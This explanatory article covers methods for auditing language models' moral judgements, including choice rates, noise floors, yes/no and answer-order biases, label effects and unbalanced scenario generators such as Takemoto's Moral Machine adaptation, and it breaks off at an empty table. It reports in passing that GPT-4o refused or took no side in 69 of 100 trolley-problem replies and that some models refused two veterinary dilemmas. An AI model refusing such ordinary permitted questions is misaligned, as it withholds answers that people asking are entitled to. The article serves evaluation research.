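# Auditing AI model judgements for confounds and scenario artefacts

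## What is measured when a model judges a scenario

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a verdict on most moral dilemmas. Researchers describe a situation (the scenario), ask the model to judge it or to choose between courses of action, and treat the answer (the elicited judgement) as evidence of what the model values or would do. Auditing these judgements means checking whether the answer depends on the situation or on something else, such as the order of the options, the wording or chance.

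If you are on an important call and your roommate badly needs help, you could ask a language model either whether to leave the call or whether to stay on it instead of helping. Anyone who answers "no" to the first question should answer "yes" to the second. Language models tend to answer "no" to both, so they advise staying in the first case and leaving in the second. The example comes from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news report on *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings. 404 Media reports gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

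Those models date from 2024, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested much newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models and still found effects of answer format in most of them. A recorded "no" therefore reflects at least three things: any leaning the model has on the dilemma, how the question was asked, and chance.

### From one reply to a choice rate

A model's answer depends partly on chance. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, so that near zero the software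 almost always draws the most likely one.

Each reply is a single draw from the model's probabilities over possible answers. Suppose those probabilities are 70% for "pull the lever" and 30% for "leave it". A researcher who asks once has a 30% chance of recording the less likely answer, and can't tell from the reply that this has happened. The choice rate, here 70%, is more useful. To estimate it, the researcher sends the identical prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counts the answers. For a rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way with ten requests, 9 with a hundred, and 3 with a thousand.

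Repeating a prompt makes the estimate more precise for that prompt only. Huang ran 1.35 million trials but calculated the uncertainty of the results from at most eighteen dilemmas, because asking about the same dilemma another thousand times provides no information about dilemmas outside the set.

### Confounds, artefacts and selection effects

A precise choice rate can still be a precise estimate of the wrong thing.

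A confound is something that varies along with the factor under study and could produce the same difference in answers. If every scenario in a test lists "save the larger group" first, a model that favours whatever comes first will look like one that favours saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025) concluded in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that biases in how options were presented had confounded earlier findings about the morals of language models.

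An artefact is a result that comes from how the test is built or worded, regardless of the model's view. For example, a preference that changes when the options are relabelled is an artefact. Oh and Demberg found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted responses.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by including some scenarios, answers or results in the analysis and leaving out others. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a track where it will kill one. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, named this problem to GPT-4o and asked "Should I pull the lever?" a hundred times. The model gave a clear yes 14 times and a clear no 17 times. In the other 69 replies, it refused or took no side. The rate of "yes" is 14% if those 69 replies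 are counted and 45% if they are excluded.

When Himmelreich asked instead whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, "yes" rose to 99%. This is a different question, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. But GPT-4o also answered "yes" every time when the prompt kept "Should I" and described the scenario instead of naming it. In most cases where an answer had been missing, then, the model would readily give a verdict when prompted differently.

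### Flip rate and noise floor

A prompt variant is a version of the prompt meant to pose the same decision in different words, order or format. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change between two versions. Verdicts can also change when the same prompt is run again. If a model picks one of two options with probability *p*, two identical requests return different verdicts with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is about 8% at *p* = 0.96, 42% at *p* = 0.7 and 50% at *p* = 0.5.

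The noise floor is the rate at which verdicts change on an identical rerun. If the floor is 8% and 8% of verdicts change after a rewording, the result is no evidence that the rewording had an effect.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) apply the idea to 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Small edits to the story, such as cutting a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of four models' verdicts. The noise floor averaged 8.3%. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. They conclude that only the change of viewpoint had an effect beyond the noise.

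The conclusion about viewpoint looks safe. The one about small edits is less secure, because the floor and the flip rate measure different things. The floor is the share of scenarios on which three identical runs failed to agree unanimously. The flip rate compares a single verdict on the edited text with the majority of three verdicts on the original. For a scenario that wavers between two verdicts, a single new run differs from the majority only a third to two thirds as often as three runs disagree among themselves. A floor counted in the same way as the flips would be roughly 3 to 5.5%, below the 7.5% flip rate. GPT-4.1, the steadiest of the four models, flipped on 7.3% of small edits, which is above its floor of 3.9% even without this adjustment.

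Chance flips should go both ways about equally, whereas a wording that pushes towards one answer should produce more flips towards that answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that flips after small edits were largely symmetric, so small edits probably tip a few borderline verdicts, but not consistently towards blame or towards excuse. The rate of chance flips should be measured with the same procedure as the flip rate for edits, by running the original prompt once more and scoring that run as if it were the edited version.

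### What survey researchers already knew

Question wording affected survey answers long before language models existed. In 1941, a researcher named Rugg published the results of asking Americans about public speeches against democracy in two ways. Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask* gives both versions, one asking whether the United States should "allow" such speeches and the other whether it should "forbid" them. According to CBS News, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, though the two answers seem to amount to the same policy.

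Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran their own experiments with the two words in the 1970s. They reported them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), which also covers people's tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes and the handling of "no opinion". Kalton and Schuman (1982) reviewed the field for the Royal Statistical Society in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. Their topics included the order of alternatives, the offer of a middle option and the treatment of "don't knows", all of which also arise when the respondent is a language model.

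Researchers can test the same model on every version of a question, which is harder to do with a person. Someone who has just heard the "allow" version will remember it when they hear the "forbid" version, so surveys usually give the two versions to different people. A fresh conversation with a model contains nothing from the previous one, so researchers can give the same model each version a thousand times.

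However, the respondents in the old experiment may not have been inconsistent, because "forbid" may be a harsher act than "not allow". Researchers have to judge whether two prompts pose the same decision, and model audits have the same difficulty. Huang asks models separately whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it, and treats the two as opposites. A respondent with no view could honestly answer "no" to both. Huang acknowledges that it is not possible to fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency using forced yes-or-no answers, and therefore also uses rating scales and free-text decisions.

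### A choice as an average over question forms

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied a formal version of the survey approach to language models. Its findings are now dated, because its 28 models range from an 80-million-parameter Google model to the original GPT-4, but its definition of a model's choice is still useful.

A model can express the same choice in many different ways, such as "A" or "I would wait for the pedestrian". Scherrer and colleagues therefore define the action likelihood as the total probability of all replies to a given prompt that express action *a*. This is the choice rate for one prompt, and they estimate it by sampling replies and counting how many express *a*.

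The second layer deals with the prompt. They put each scenario into six question forms, made from three templates and two orders of the actions. One template asks for "A" or "B", another asks the model to repeat the action it prefers, and the last asks it to compare the two. Then they average:

$$p(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

Here *x* is the scenario with its question, *z*(*x*) is the same question in form *z*, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of forms, and *p*(*z*) is the weight given to each form. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all six forms equally, and sampled ten replies per form for hard scenarios and five for easy ones. They call the result the marginal action likelihood, which is the chance that the model picks action *a* when the question's form is chosen at random.

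They average over templates and orders because they want to know what a model chooses regardless of exact wording, which earlier work had shown affects the answer. Suppose the three templates yield choice rates of 90%, 90% and 80% for an action when it comes first, and 50%, 40% and 30% when it comes second. A study that used only the first prompt would report a strong preference, but the average over all six is 63%. Each order appears equally often, so a constant bias towards the first position raises the rate in one half of the prompts as much as it lowers it in the other, and cancels out in the average.

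However, the analyst has to choose the weights. Using only the first template would give 70% from the same numbers, and using only the third would give 55%. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must make this choice because nobody knows how often real users use each phrasing, and that a different choice can change the inference.

An average over question forms can also hide differences in how models answer. A model that always takes the first option scores 50%, and so does one that is evenly split under every form. A model that never gives a valid answer also scores 50%, because Scherrer and colleagues entered 0.5 for any form that produced none. To separate the first two cases, they also measured question-form consistency, which equals 1 when all forms yield the same choice rates and falls to 0 for the model that always takes the first option. This measure showed that three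 small OpenAI models that had looked undecided on easy scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, were quite certain within each form, but their choices conflicted between forms.

Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, presented evidence that combining several questions into a single index does not adequately solve the wording problem. An average over six forms is such an index, so it should appear next to the six numbers it came from.

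### Where single verdicts do damage

Huang names three settings in which people read one binary answer as the model's judgement: safety evaluations that ask whether an action is acceptable, moral test batteries that record approval or opposition, and judge models that grade other models' work as pass or fail. A model that leans towards "no" will reject deception when asked "Is it acceptable to deceive the user?" but appear to tolerate it when asked "Is it wrong to deceive the user?", so whether it passes depends on how the question is worded. A gap between two models' scores may reflect a difference in values, or only a difference in how strongly each leans towards a word.

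Checks are common in this research but far from universal. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, all but one of which tested the models' verdicts. Forty-five dealt in some way with how a scenario's presentation affects the response, and only 28 looked at whether judgements stay consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

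Comparing models with people raises a further difficulty. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions that human participants had answered. The researchers knew that option order and labels can sway a model, but they kept the original format so that the two sets of answers would be comparable, and ran supplementary checks for bias. That choice is defensible, but Cheung and colleagues found that models and people differ in whether they lean towards "no", so the same wording does not test both in the same way.

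### The order of an audit

The steps of an audit have a natural order, since the later ones rely on numbers from the earlier ones.

1. Rerun the identical prompt. This yields the choice rate and the noise floor, without which no flip rate means much.
2. Vary the format (option order, labels, the direction of the question) and leave the scenario alone. Any pull found here would otherwise leak into every comparison between scenarios.
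3. Vary the scenario, changing its features separately or in every combination, to see which of them the verdict follows.
4. Account for missing answers. Count refusals and evasions under each variant, and check whether they pile up under one wording, as GPT-4o's did on the trolley problem.
5. Combine the variants into one estimate, with the weights stated and the spread beside it. This has to wait for the count of missing answers, because the average depends on what the analyst does with the blanks.
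6. Compare the estimate with other measures, such as ratings on a scale or decisions in free text. Verdicts can agree across every yes-or-no variant and still owe something to the yes-or-no format, which only a different kind of measure can expose.

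## Answer order, labels and the words "yes" and "no"

The roommate example came from four studies by Cheung and colleagues, which show how much a model's moral advice can depend on the direction of the question. In the first study, four chatbot models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct) and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes thirteen as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine as conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

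In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, a preference psychologists call omission bias. The bias also appeared in the other nine problems. According to 404 Media, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant doing something, and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time either way.

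A model that appears to show omission bias, a preference for inaction, may instead be biased towards the word "no". Either bias would lead it to answer "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" Asking whether to stay on the call distinguishes them, because only a bias towards the word would still produce a "no".

The second study, with 474 people, reversed the questions in this way. Cheung and colleagues found that the models leaned towards inaction and that most of them also leaned towards "no", whatever it implied. People leaned only towards inaction. The third study, with 491 people and the everyday dilemmas from Reddit, gave the same result, though the lean towards "no" varied between models. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, covered slightly older models and reported GPT-4o as an exception.

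The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning had neither, nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused the biases. That conclusion is reasonable for Llama 3.1 but does not extend to chatbots in general, since some later ones favour "yes" or show no clear preference.

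### What a single "no" contains

Suppose a prompt ends "Do you approve? Answer only with yes or no", and the model replies "no". With that one token, it has given the negative verdict, used the word "no" and picked the second option. The model may have replied this way because it tends not to affirm things, because it favours the word "no" whatever the word stands for, or because it favours the last option.

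Reversing the question also rules out the model's view of the dilemma as an explanation, because "no" now supports the opposite course of action. It doesn't separate the other three explanations, because in both versions "no" is the negative verdict, the same word and the second option. Any or all of them could contribute to the yes–no gap that Cheung and colleagues measured.

The remedy for a bias towards "no" depends on its source. Averaging over both printed orders cancels the effect of a preference for the last option, but not of a preference for the word "no". Replacing the words with letters avoids the preference for the word, but neither change would correct for a reluctance to affirm.

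### Crossing order with labels

A crossed design runs every combination of several factors, so each factor's effect can be averaged over all the others. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) applied this design to a task with no moral content. Each prompt showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three groups of five countries, and asked whether the second or the third set was closer to the first. The sets were drawn at random, so across many prompts GPT-4 should choose the second and third sets about equally often.

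They varied five things with two settings each:

- the type of label (letters or symbols)
- which label came first
- which set came first
- whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set
- whether it asked for an explanation

That makes 32 versions of each comparison, and with 180 comparisons it came to 5,760 prompts.

GPT-4 picked the option listed first 63% of the time. When the labels were letters, it picked "B" over "C" 74% of the time. Using symbols instead nearly removed the label effect, with "%" picked over "\*" 54% of the time, but raised the share of first-option choices from 54% to 73%. Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 relied more on order when the labels gave it less basis for choosing. A researcher who fixed the labels and checked nothing else would have increased the order bias without noticing.

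GPT-4 did worst with the most natural layout, in which the prompt listed A, B and C in alphabetical order. "B" was then both the favoured letter and the first option, and GPT-4 chose it 92% of the time when asked which set was closer. Llama 3.1 did worst with symbols, choosing "%" in 99% of cases under one layout. A layout that is safe for one model may therefore be a bad choice for another.

In a second experiment with 64,800 prompts, some prompts ended with a statement that the order and labels were random, but this did not remove the order bias. GPT-4 still chose the first option 64% of the time. The statement led Llama 3.1 to favour the second option instead, and more strongly.

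Taking the majority answer over all 32 versions did work. The set that should have won half the time then won 50.01% of the time with GPT-4 and 50.06% with Llama 3.1. But the design almost guarantees this result, since even a model that always answered "B" would produce a 50% win rate. Better evidence comes from a follow-up with single words, in which Brucks and Toubia compared GPT-4's answers with a separate statistical measure of similarity between words. Majority answers were less biased and, by that measure, more accurate.

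These models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The method is less dated, but this experiment could not detect a preference for affirming or denying, because choosing between two sets of countries involves no approval or disapproval.

### Separating the leaning from the bias

Huang extended the crossing to yes-or-no moral questions, using dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each dilemma, weighing costs and benefits favours one course of action, and a moral rule favours the other. Each prompt contains the story, followed by a question about the cost–benefit course that begins either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE". The two versions are otherwise identical.

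Two choice rates come out of this. The first, *p*₊, is how often the model supports the cost–benefit course when "yes" is the supporting answer, which is its rate of "yes" to "approve". The second, *p*₋, is how often it supports the same course when "no" is the supporting answer, which is its rate of "no" to "oppose". A model whose answers depended only on the dilemma would have the same rate in both. From the two rates Huang calculates

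$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad\qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The stance, *z*, is the average of the two rates, rescaled to run from −1 (always follows the rule) through 0 (no leaning) to +1 (always takes the cost–benefit course). The bias, *b*, is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no". A model that always answers "no" has *p*₊ = 0 and *p*₋ = 1, which gives a bias of −1 and a stance of 0.

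The next step is to ask everything again with the answers in the other order, "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Here is an invented example:

| Printed first | *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Stance *z* | Bias *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "no" | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The stance is 0.20 in both rows, so printed order has no effect on the estimated leaning. The bias falls from 0.50 to 0.10. A preference for the word "yes" adds to the bias in both rows, whereas a preference for the first option adds to it when "yes" comes first and subtracts from it when "no" does. Half the sum of the two biases therefore gives the word term, and half the difference gives the position term:

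$$\text{word} = \frac{0.50 + 0.10}{2} = 0.30 \qquad\qquad \text{position} = \frac{0.50 - 0.10}{2} = 0.20$$

This invented model has a fairly strong bias towards "yes", a weaker bias towards whichever option comes first, and a slight preference for the cost–benefit course. A researcher who had asked only "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" would have recorded 85% approval.

A large bias also limits how strong a stance can be measured from the answers. Since both rates lie between 0 and 1, the absolute values of *z* and *b* add up to at most 1. If a model's bias is −0.9, its measured stance must be between −0.1 and +0.1, however strong its views are.

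### Neutral labels and the affirmative verdict

The word term still combines a bias toward the word "yes" with a bias toward affirming. Every prompt so far has used "yes" for the affirmative verdict, so either bias would produce the same numbers. Separating them requires prompts that use a different word for that verdict.

In Huang's prompts, the model answers, for example, "A" for yes and "B" for no, and half the prompts swap the letters. Combining the two verbs (approve or oppose), the two meanings of the letters and their two printed orders gives eight versions of each question. Each affirmative verdict counts as +1 and each negative one as −1, and the score is the average over the eight versions. A preference for "A" cancels out because "A" means yes in four versions and no in the other four. A preference for the first option cancels in the same way. The model's view of the dilemma also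 cancels, since a model that approves of a course of action should deny opposing it. The remaining score measures verdict attachment, a preference for giving the affirmative verdict as such.

In one configuration of GPT-5.6-Luna, the average was +0.42, so 71% of its verdicts were "yes" in a design where a model with coherent answers would give 50%. Combined with its stance in the same prompts (−0.28), this implies that it answered "yes" about 57% of the time when asked whether it approved of something and about 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed the same thing.

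Letter labels can also bias answers. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 had label pulls of 0.40 and 0.32 between "A" and "B". For Opus 5, the pull almost vanished with "1" and "2". Huang tried thirteen pairs of labels, including symbols and the words for yes and no in four languages, and found that the pull generally grew as the labels came closer to a real yes and no. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.05 with "1" and "2" and 0.39 with "I do" and "I do not". Using letters with fixed meanings would replace one word bias with another, so each label has to stand for each verdict equally often.

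### Ten models compared

The full panel had ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most of them tested in July and August 2026. Huang ran them in 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning the models did, and put 20 dilemmas to each. There were 1.35 million trials in total.

The table gives averages for eight of the models. Reasoning was off for all except Gemini 3 Flash, which Huang tested only with high reasoning. The second column shows the bias a study would find if it reversed the question but always printed "yes" first. This bias is the sum of the word and position terms, apart from rounding. Negative values mean a bias towards "no" or towards the option printed last.

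| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
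| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 is the most extreme case of surface bias. It answered "no" about 95% of the time, whichever verb the question used, but when letters replaced the words, almost none of this bias remained as a preference for the negative verdict. Its yes-or-no answers therefore contain hardly any information about how it judges the dilemmas. Position accounts for nearly half of Haiku 4.5's bias towards "no", because the model tends to choose the last option and the usual instruction to answer "yes or no" puts "no" last.

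GPT-5.6-Luna is the opposite case. A conventional audit that reversed the question would find a bias of −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, and would probably pass the model. But with neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna has the largest verdict attachment in the panel. GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 5 show a milder form of the same pattern.

Some newer models still show the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues reported, but not all chatbots do. With "yes" printed first, 12 of the 23 configurations leaned clearly towards "no", three leaned clearly towards "yes", and eight had no clear lean. Huang also asked three of the models reversed questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues. The share of question pairs that got "no" twice exceeded the share that got "yes" twice by 86 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5, 58 for Haiku 4.5 and 33 for GPT-5.6-Luna.

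Removing the format effects can also expose a real difference between models. Gemini 3 Flash has almost no format bias in the table, and its stance with A/B labels is +0.83, while every other configuration lies between −0.29 and +0.35. It chooses the cost–benefit option in most of the dilemmas. Its numerical ratings show the same preference, even when the scale is reversed, and it justifies its choices by their consequences. This looks like a substantive disagreement with the other models, which a test that recorded one word per dilemma could not have distinguished from a bias towards "yes".

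These averages rest on at most 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. A simulation suggests that Huang's nominal 95% intervals cover about 90% on average. The overall finding still holds. Of 276 estimated effects, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance alone. After a correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one bias of meaningful size. The result for Sonnet 4.5 with letters is weaker than it looks, because unreadable answers reduced it to 11 dilemmas.

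### Why a small bias may only mean easy dilemmas

A model that is certain about every dilemma in a test will show almost no format bias, even if it has one. If it would approve of an act 99.9% of the time, a nudge towards "no" will barely change its answers. To tell robustness from certainty, a researcher needs to measure how close each dilemma is to the point where the model is undecided, without using yes-or-no answers.

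Huang used ratings for this. One prompt asks how morally acceptable a given course is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and another asks the same about the alternative. If a model rates one course 7 and the other 4, the difference is 3 out of 10, or 0.3. The stance estimate θ (theta) is the average of such differences over 24 versions of the question. The versions combine two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should"), both directions of the scale and both courses. Like *z*, θ runs from −1 to +1.

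Ratings have format effects too. Depending on the configuration, θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the question. For the median configuration, about 90% of that variation came from the form of the question and 10% from chance. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" mattered most. But ratings are still much more stable than yes-or-no answers, whose biases reach 0.9 on a scale of the same length.

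With θ in hand, Huang fits a curve for how the yes-or-no answers depend on it:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The parameter *m*, the model's susceptibility, measures how far the format shifts the answer, in the same units as θ. If *m* = 0.2, the model answers as if its rating of the dilemma had moved by 0.2. The parameter *s* measures how gradually the answers change as θ moves away from zero. A decisive model has a small *s* and gives near-certain answers even when its ratings of the two courses are close.

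Take a model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1:

| θ | *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Bias *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The susceptibility is the same in every row, but the bias is 0.68 on a dilemma with θ = 0.1 and about 0.002 on one with θ = 0.8. A test made up of dilemmas like the second would find almost no bias in this model, even though the model would still reverse its advice on hard cases depending on the wording.

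The formula also shows that format bias shrinks *z* towards zero without changing its direction. At θ = 0.1, the two rates give a stance of 0.22, while a model with the same θ and *s* but no susceptibility would score 0.46. A low *z* in a heavily biased model is therefore weak evidence that the model is undecided.

In Huang's panel, a small average bias had several explanations. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where any pull from the words should have been easy to see, yet its fitted *m* for the word effect was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. That is good evidence of a weak word effect, though the same configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on just three dilemmas. Its bias averaged −0.06 on the actual set, but its fitted word effect (*m*/*s* = −1.2) implies a bias of about −0.54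 on a perfectly balanced dilemma. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning (*s* = 0.03) was so decisive that the data can't establish how susceptible it is.

Huang tested the fit by using it to predict Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas before looking at any of the model's yes-or-no answers to them. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49. For position, the predicted term was −0.37 and the observed one −0.32. The success was modest, because predictions for individual dilemmas were poor (correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 with the observed values), and assuming that the old average still held would have been more accurate for position. The evidence supports the formula better as an explanation of why easy dilemmas hide bias than as a forecasting tool.

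### Whether "approve" and "oppose" are opposites

All of these calculations treat "approve" and "oppose" as opposites, so if a respondent with no view honestly answered "no" to both, the calculations would count that as a bias towards "no".

Neutrality does not explain the largest biases, though. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both without reasoning, were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet Sonnet 4.5's word term was −0.70 and GPT-5.4 mini's was +0.01. Being undecided therefore doesn't by itself make a model answer "no". Huang also found that the bias toward "no" shrinks sharply when arbitrary labels replace the words, which should not happen if "no" expressed a lack of opinion. Neutrality also cannot explain GPT-5.6-Luna's bias, since its excess answers are "yes".

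A stronger test reverses the question in a different way. Huang repeated the yes-or-no and labelled questions on three configurations, replacing the approve/oppose pair with two questions about complementary actions, like "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?". The lean towards "no" grew in Haiku 4.5 (from −0.74 to −0.94) and in Sonnet 4.5 (from −0.91 to −0.96). So the surface biases do not depend on the verb "oppose", although their size depends on the method.

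GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment was less robust to changes of label. It fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with the labels "A" and "B", and from +0.38 to +0.07 with "1" and "2", and neither of the lower figures is distinguishable from zero. A word effect also appeared in its yes-or-no answers, which went from −0.03 to −0.29, while its stance hardly moved (−0.16 and −0.11). The figure of +0.42 therefore describes how this model responds to the approve/oppose pair, not a general trait.

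It is also unclear why the original yes-or-no questions did not reveal the attachment. An attachment of +0.42 should have produced a bias towards "yes" unless something offset it, and the natural candidate is an equally strong pull towards the word "no". The changes under the new questions fit this idea. The attachment shrank by 0.29 and the bias moved towards "no" by 0.26, as would be expected if the pull towards "no" stayed constant while the attachment offsetting it weakened. But another of Huang's results does not fit. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, each standing for each verdict equally often, GPT-5.6-Luna had an attachment of +0.36 and almost no pull towards either word (0.02). The labelled format makes the model translate its verdict into a code, which may produce some of the attachment the format was designed to reveal.

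## Features of a scenario that vary together

Balancing the labels and order of the answers removes effects of the question's format, but features of the scenarios can still vary together. Suppose a model has to choose whom a runaway car will hit, and it usually spares the young. If the old people in those scenarios were mostly crossing on a red light, the choices may depend on age, jaywalking, or both.

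### Building scenarios from random parts

Researchers usually separate features that vary together by writing factorial scenarios. They make a template with slots for features such as age, sex, legality and the number of people, and a program fills each slot at random. The approach comes from surveys. A classical survey experiment often changes a whole description at once, and Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto pointed out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014) that this design cannot identify which parts of the description influenced people.

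The best-known moral version is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) puts the total at 39.61 million choices by 2.3 million people. Its results take the form of average marginal component effects (AMCEs). An AMCE is the change in a group's chance of being spared when one attribute changes and everything else varies at random. For age, it is

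$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}, X) - \Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}, X)\big]$$

where *X* stands for all the other features of the scenario and $\mathbb{E}_X$ for the average over their random values. The worldwide figure for age was 0.49, so a young group was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than an old one. When every choice sets a young group against an old one, that means sparing the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

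Some publications rescale these numbers so that the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. Japan had the weakest preference for saving the larger group, but its unscaled AMCE was still 0.374, so a rescaled score of 0 doesn't mean indifference.

An AMCE is also an average over the scenarios the generator produced. A model might always save one human over one dog but choose inconsistently between one human and five dogs. Its AMCE for species would then depend on how often the dogs outnumbered the humans, so two studies could correctly report different values for the same model.

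Random filling must make each attribute independent of everything else in the prompt. Suppose a model ignores age and spares the law-abiding group 80% of the time, in scenarios where exactly one group is crossing legally. If the old are the law-abiding group in 75% of scenarios, the model spares them in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of cases. The AMCE for age is then 0.30 in favour of the old, even though the model ignores age. If the old are law-abiding in half the scenarios, the AMCE is zero.

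The position of each outcome is also a feature of the scenario. The Moral Machine website randomised which outcome appeared on the left of the screen, according to the notes to *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023). The best-known adaptation for language models did not balance the positions.

### Takemoto's self-driving-car dilemmas

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned the dilemmas into text. Each prompt described a car with failed brakes and two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 received 50,000 scenarios each, and GPT-4 received 10,000. Takemoto dropped replies that chose neither case and calculated average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for nine attributes.

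Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. Contrary to human preferences, all the models except Llama 2 mildly favoured less fit people over athletes. GPT-4 also had stronger preferences than people on several attributes. Takemoto concluded that language models might make more uncompromising decisions than humans.

Oh and Demberg first repeated the Llama 2 experiment and got nearly identical results. They then presented the same scenarios in three other formats. One labelled the first outcome "Case 2" and the second "Case 1". Another kept the labels in their usual order and swapped the outcomes. The third replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)". With the letter labels, Llama 2 nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

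The letter result led Oh and Demberg to count how often Takemoto's generator had put each group in each case. A model that always picks the second option should show no preferences in a balanced experiment, because each kind of person would appear second about half the time, but Llama 2's preferences were strong and statistically significant.

The generator had put the pets in Case 1 in 6,278 of 8,317 scenarios and the humans in the other 2,039. A model that always answers "Case 1" would therefore choose the pets 75.5% of the time and the humans 24.5%. This apparent preference for pets, 0.51, is slightly larger than people's preference for sparing the young. Oh and Demberg rewrote the generator so that each group was equally likely to come first. The same model would now choose the pets 4,115 times and the humans 4,176 times, a difference of less than 0.01.

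The other primary attributes had the same fault. The table, calculated from Oh and Demberg's counts, shows the preferences a model would appear to have if it always answered "Case 1".

| Groups compared | Times in Case 1, original | Apparent preference | Times in Case 1, rebalanced | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
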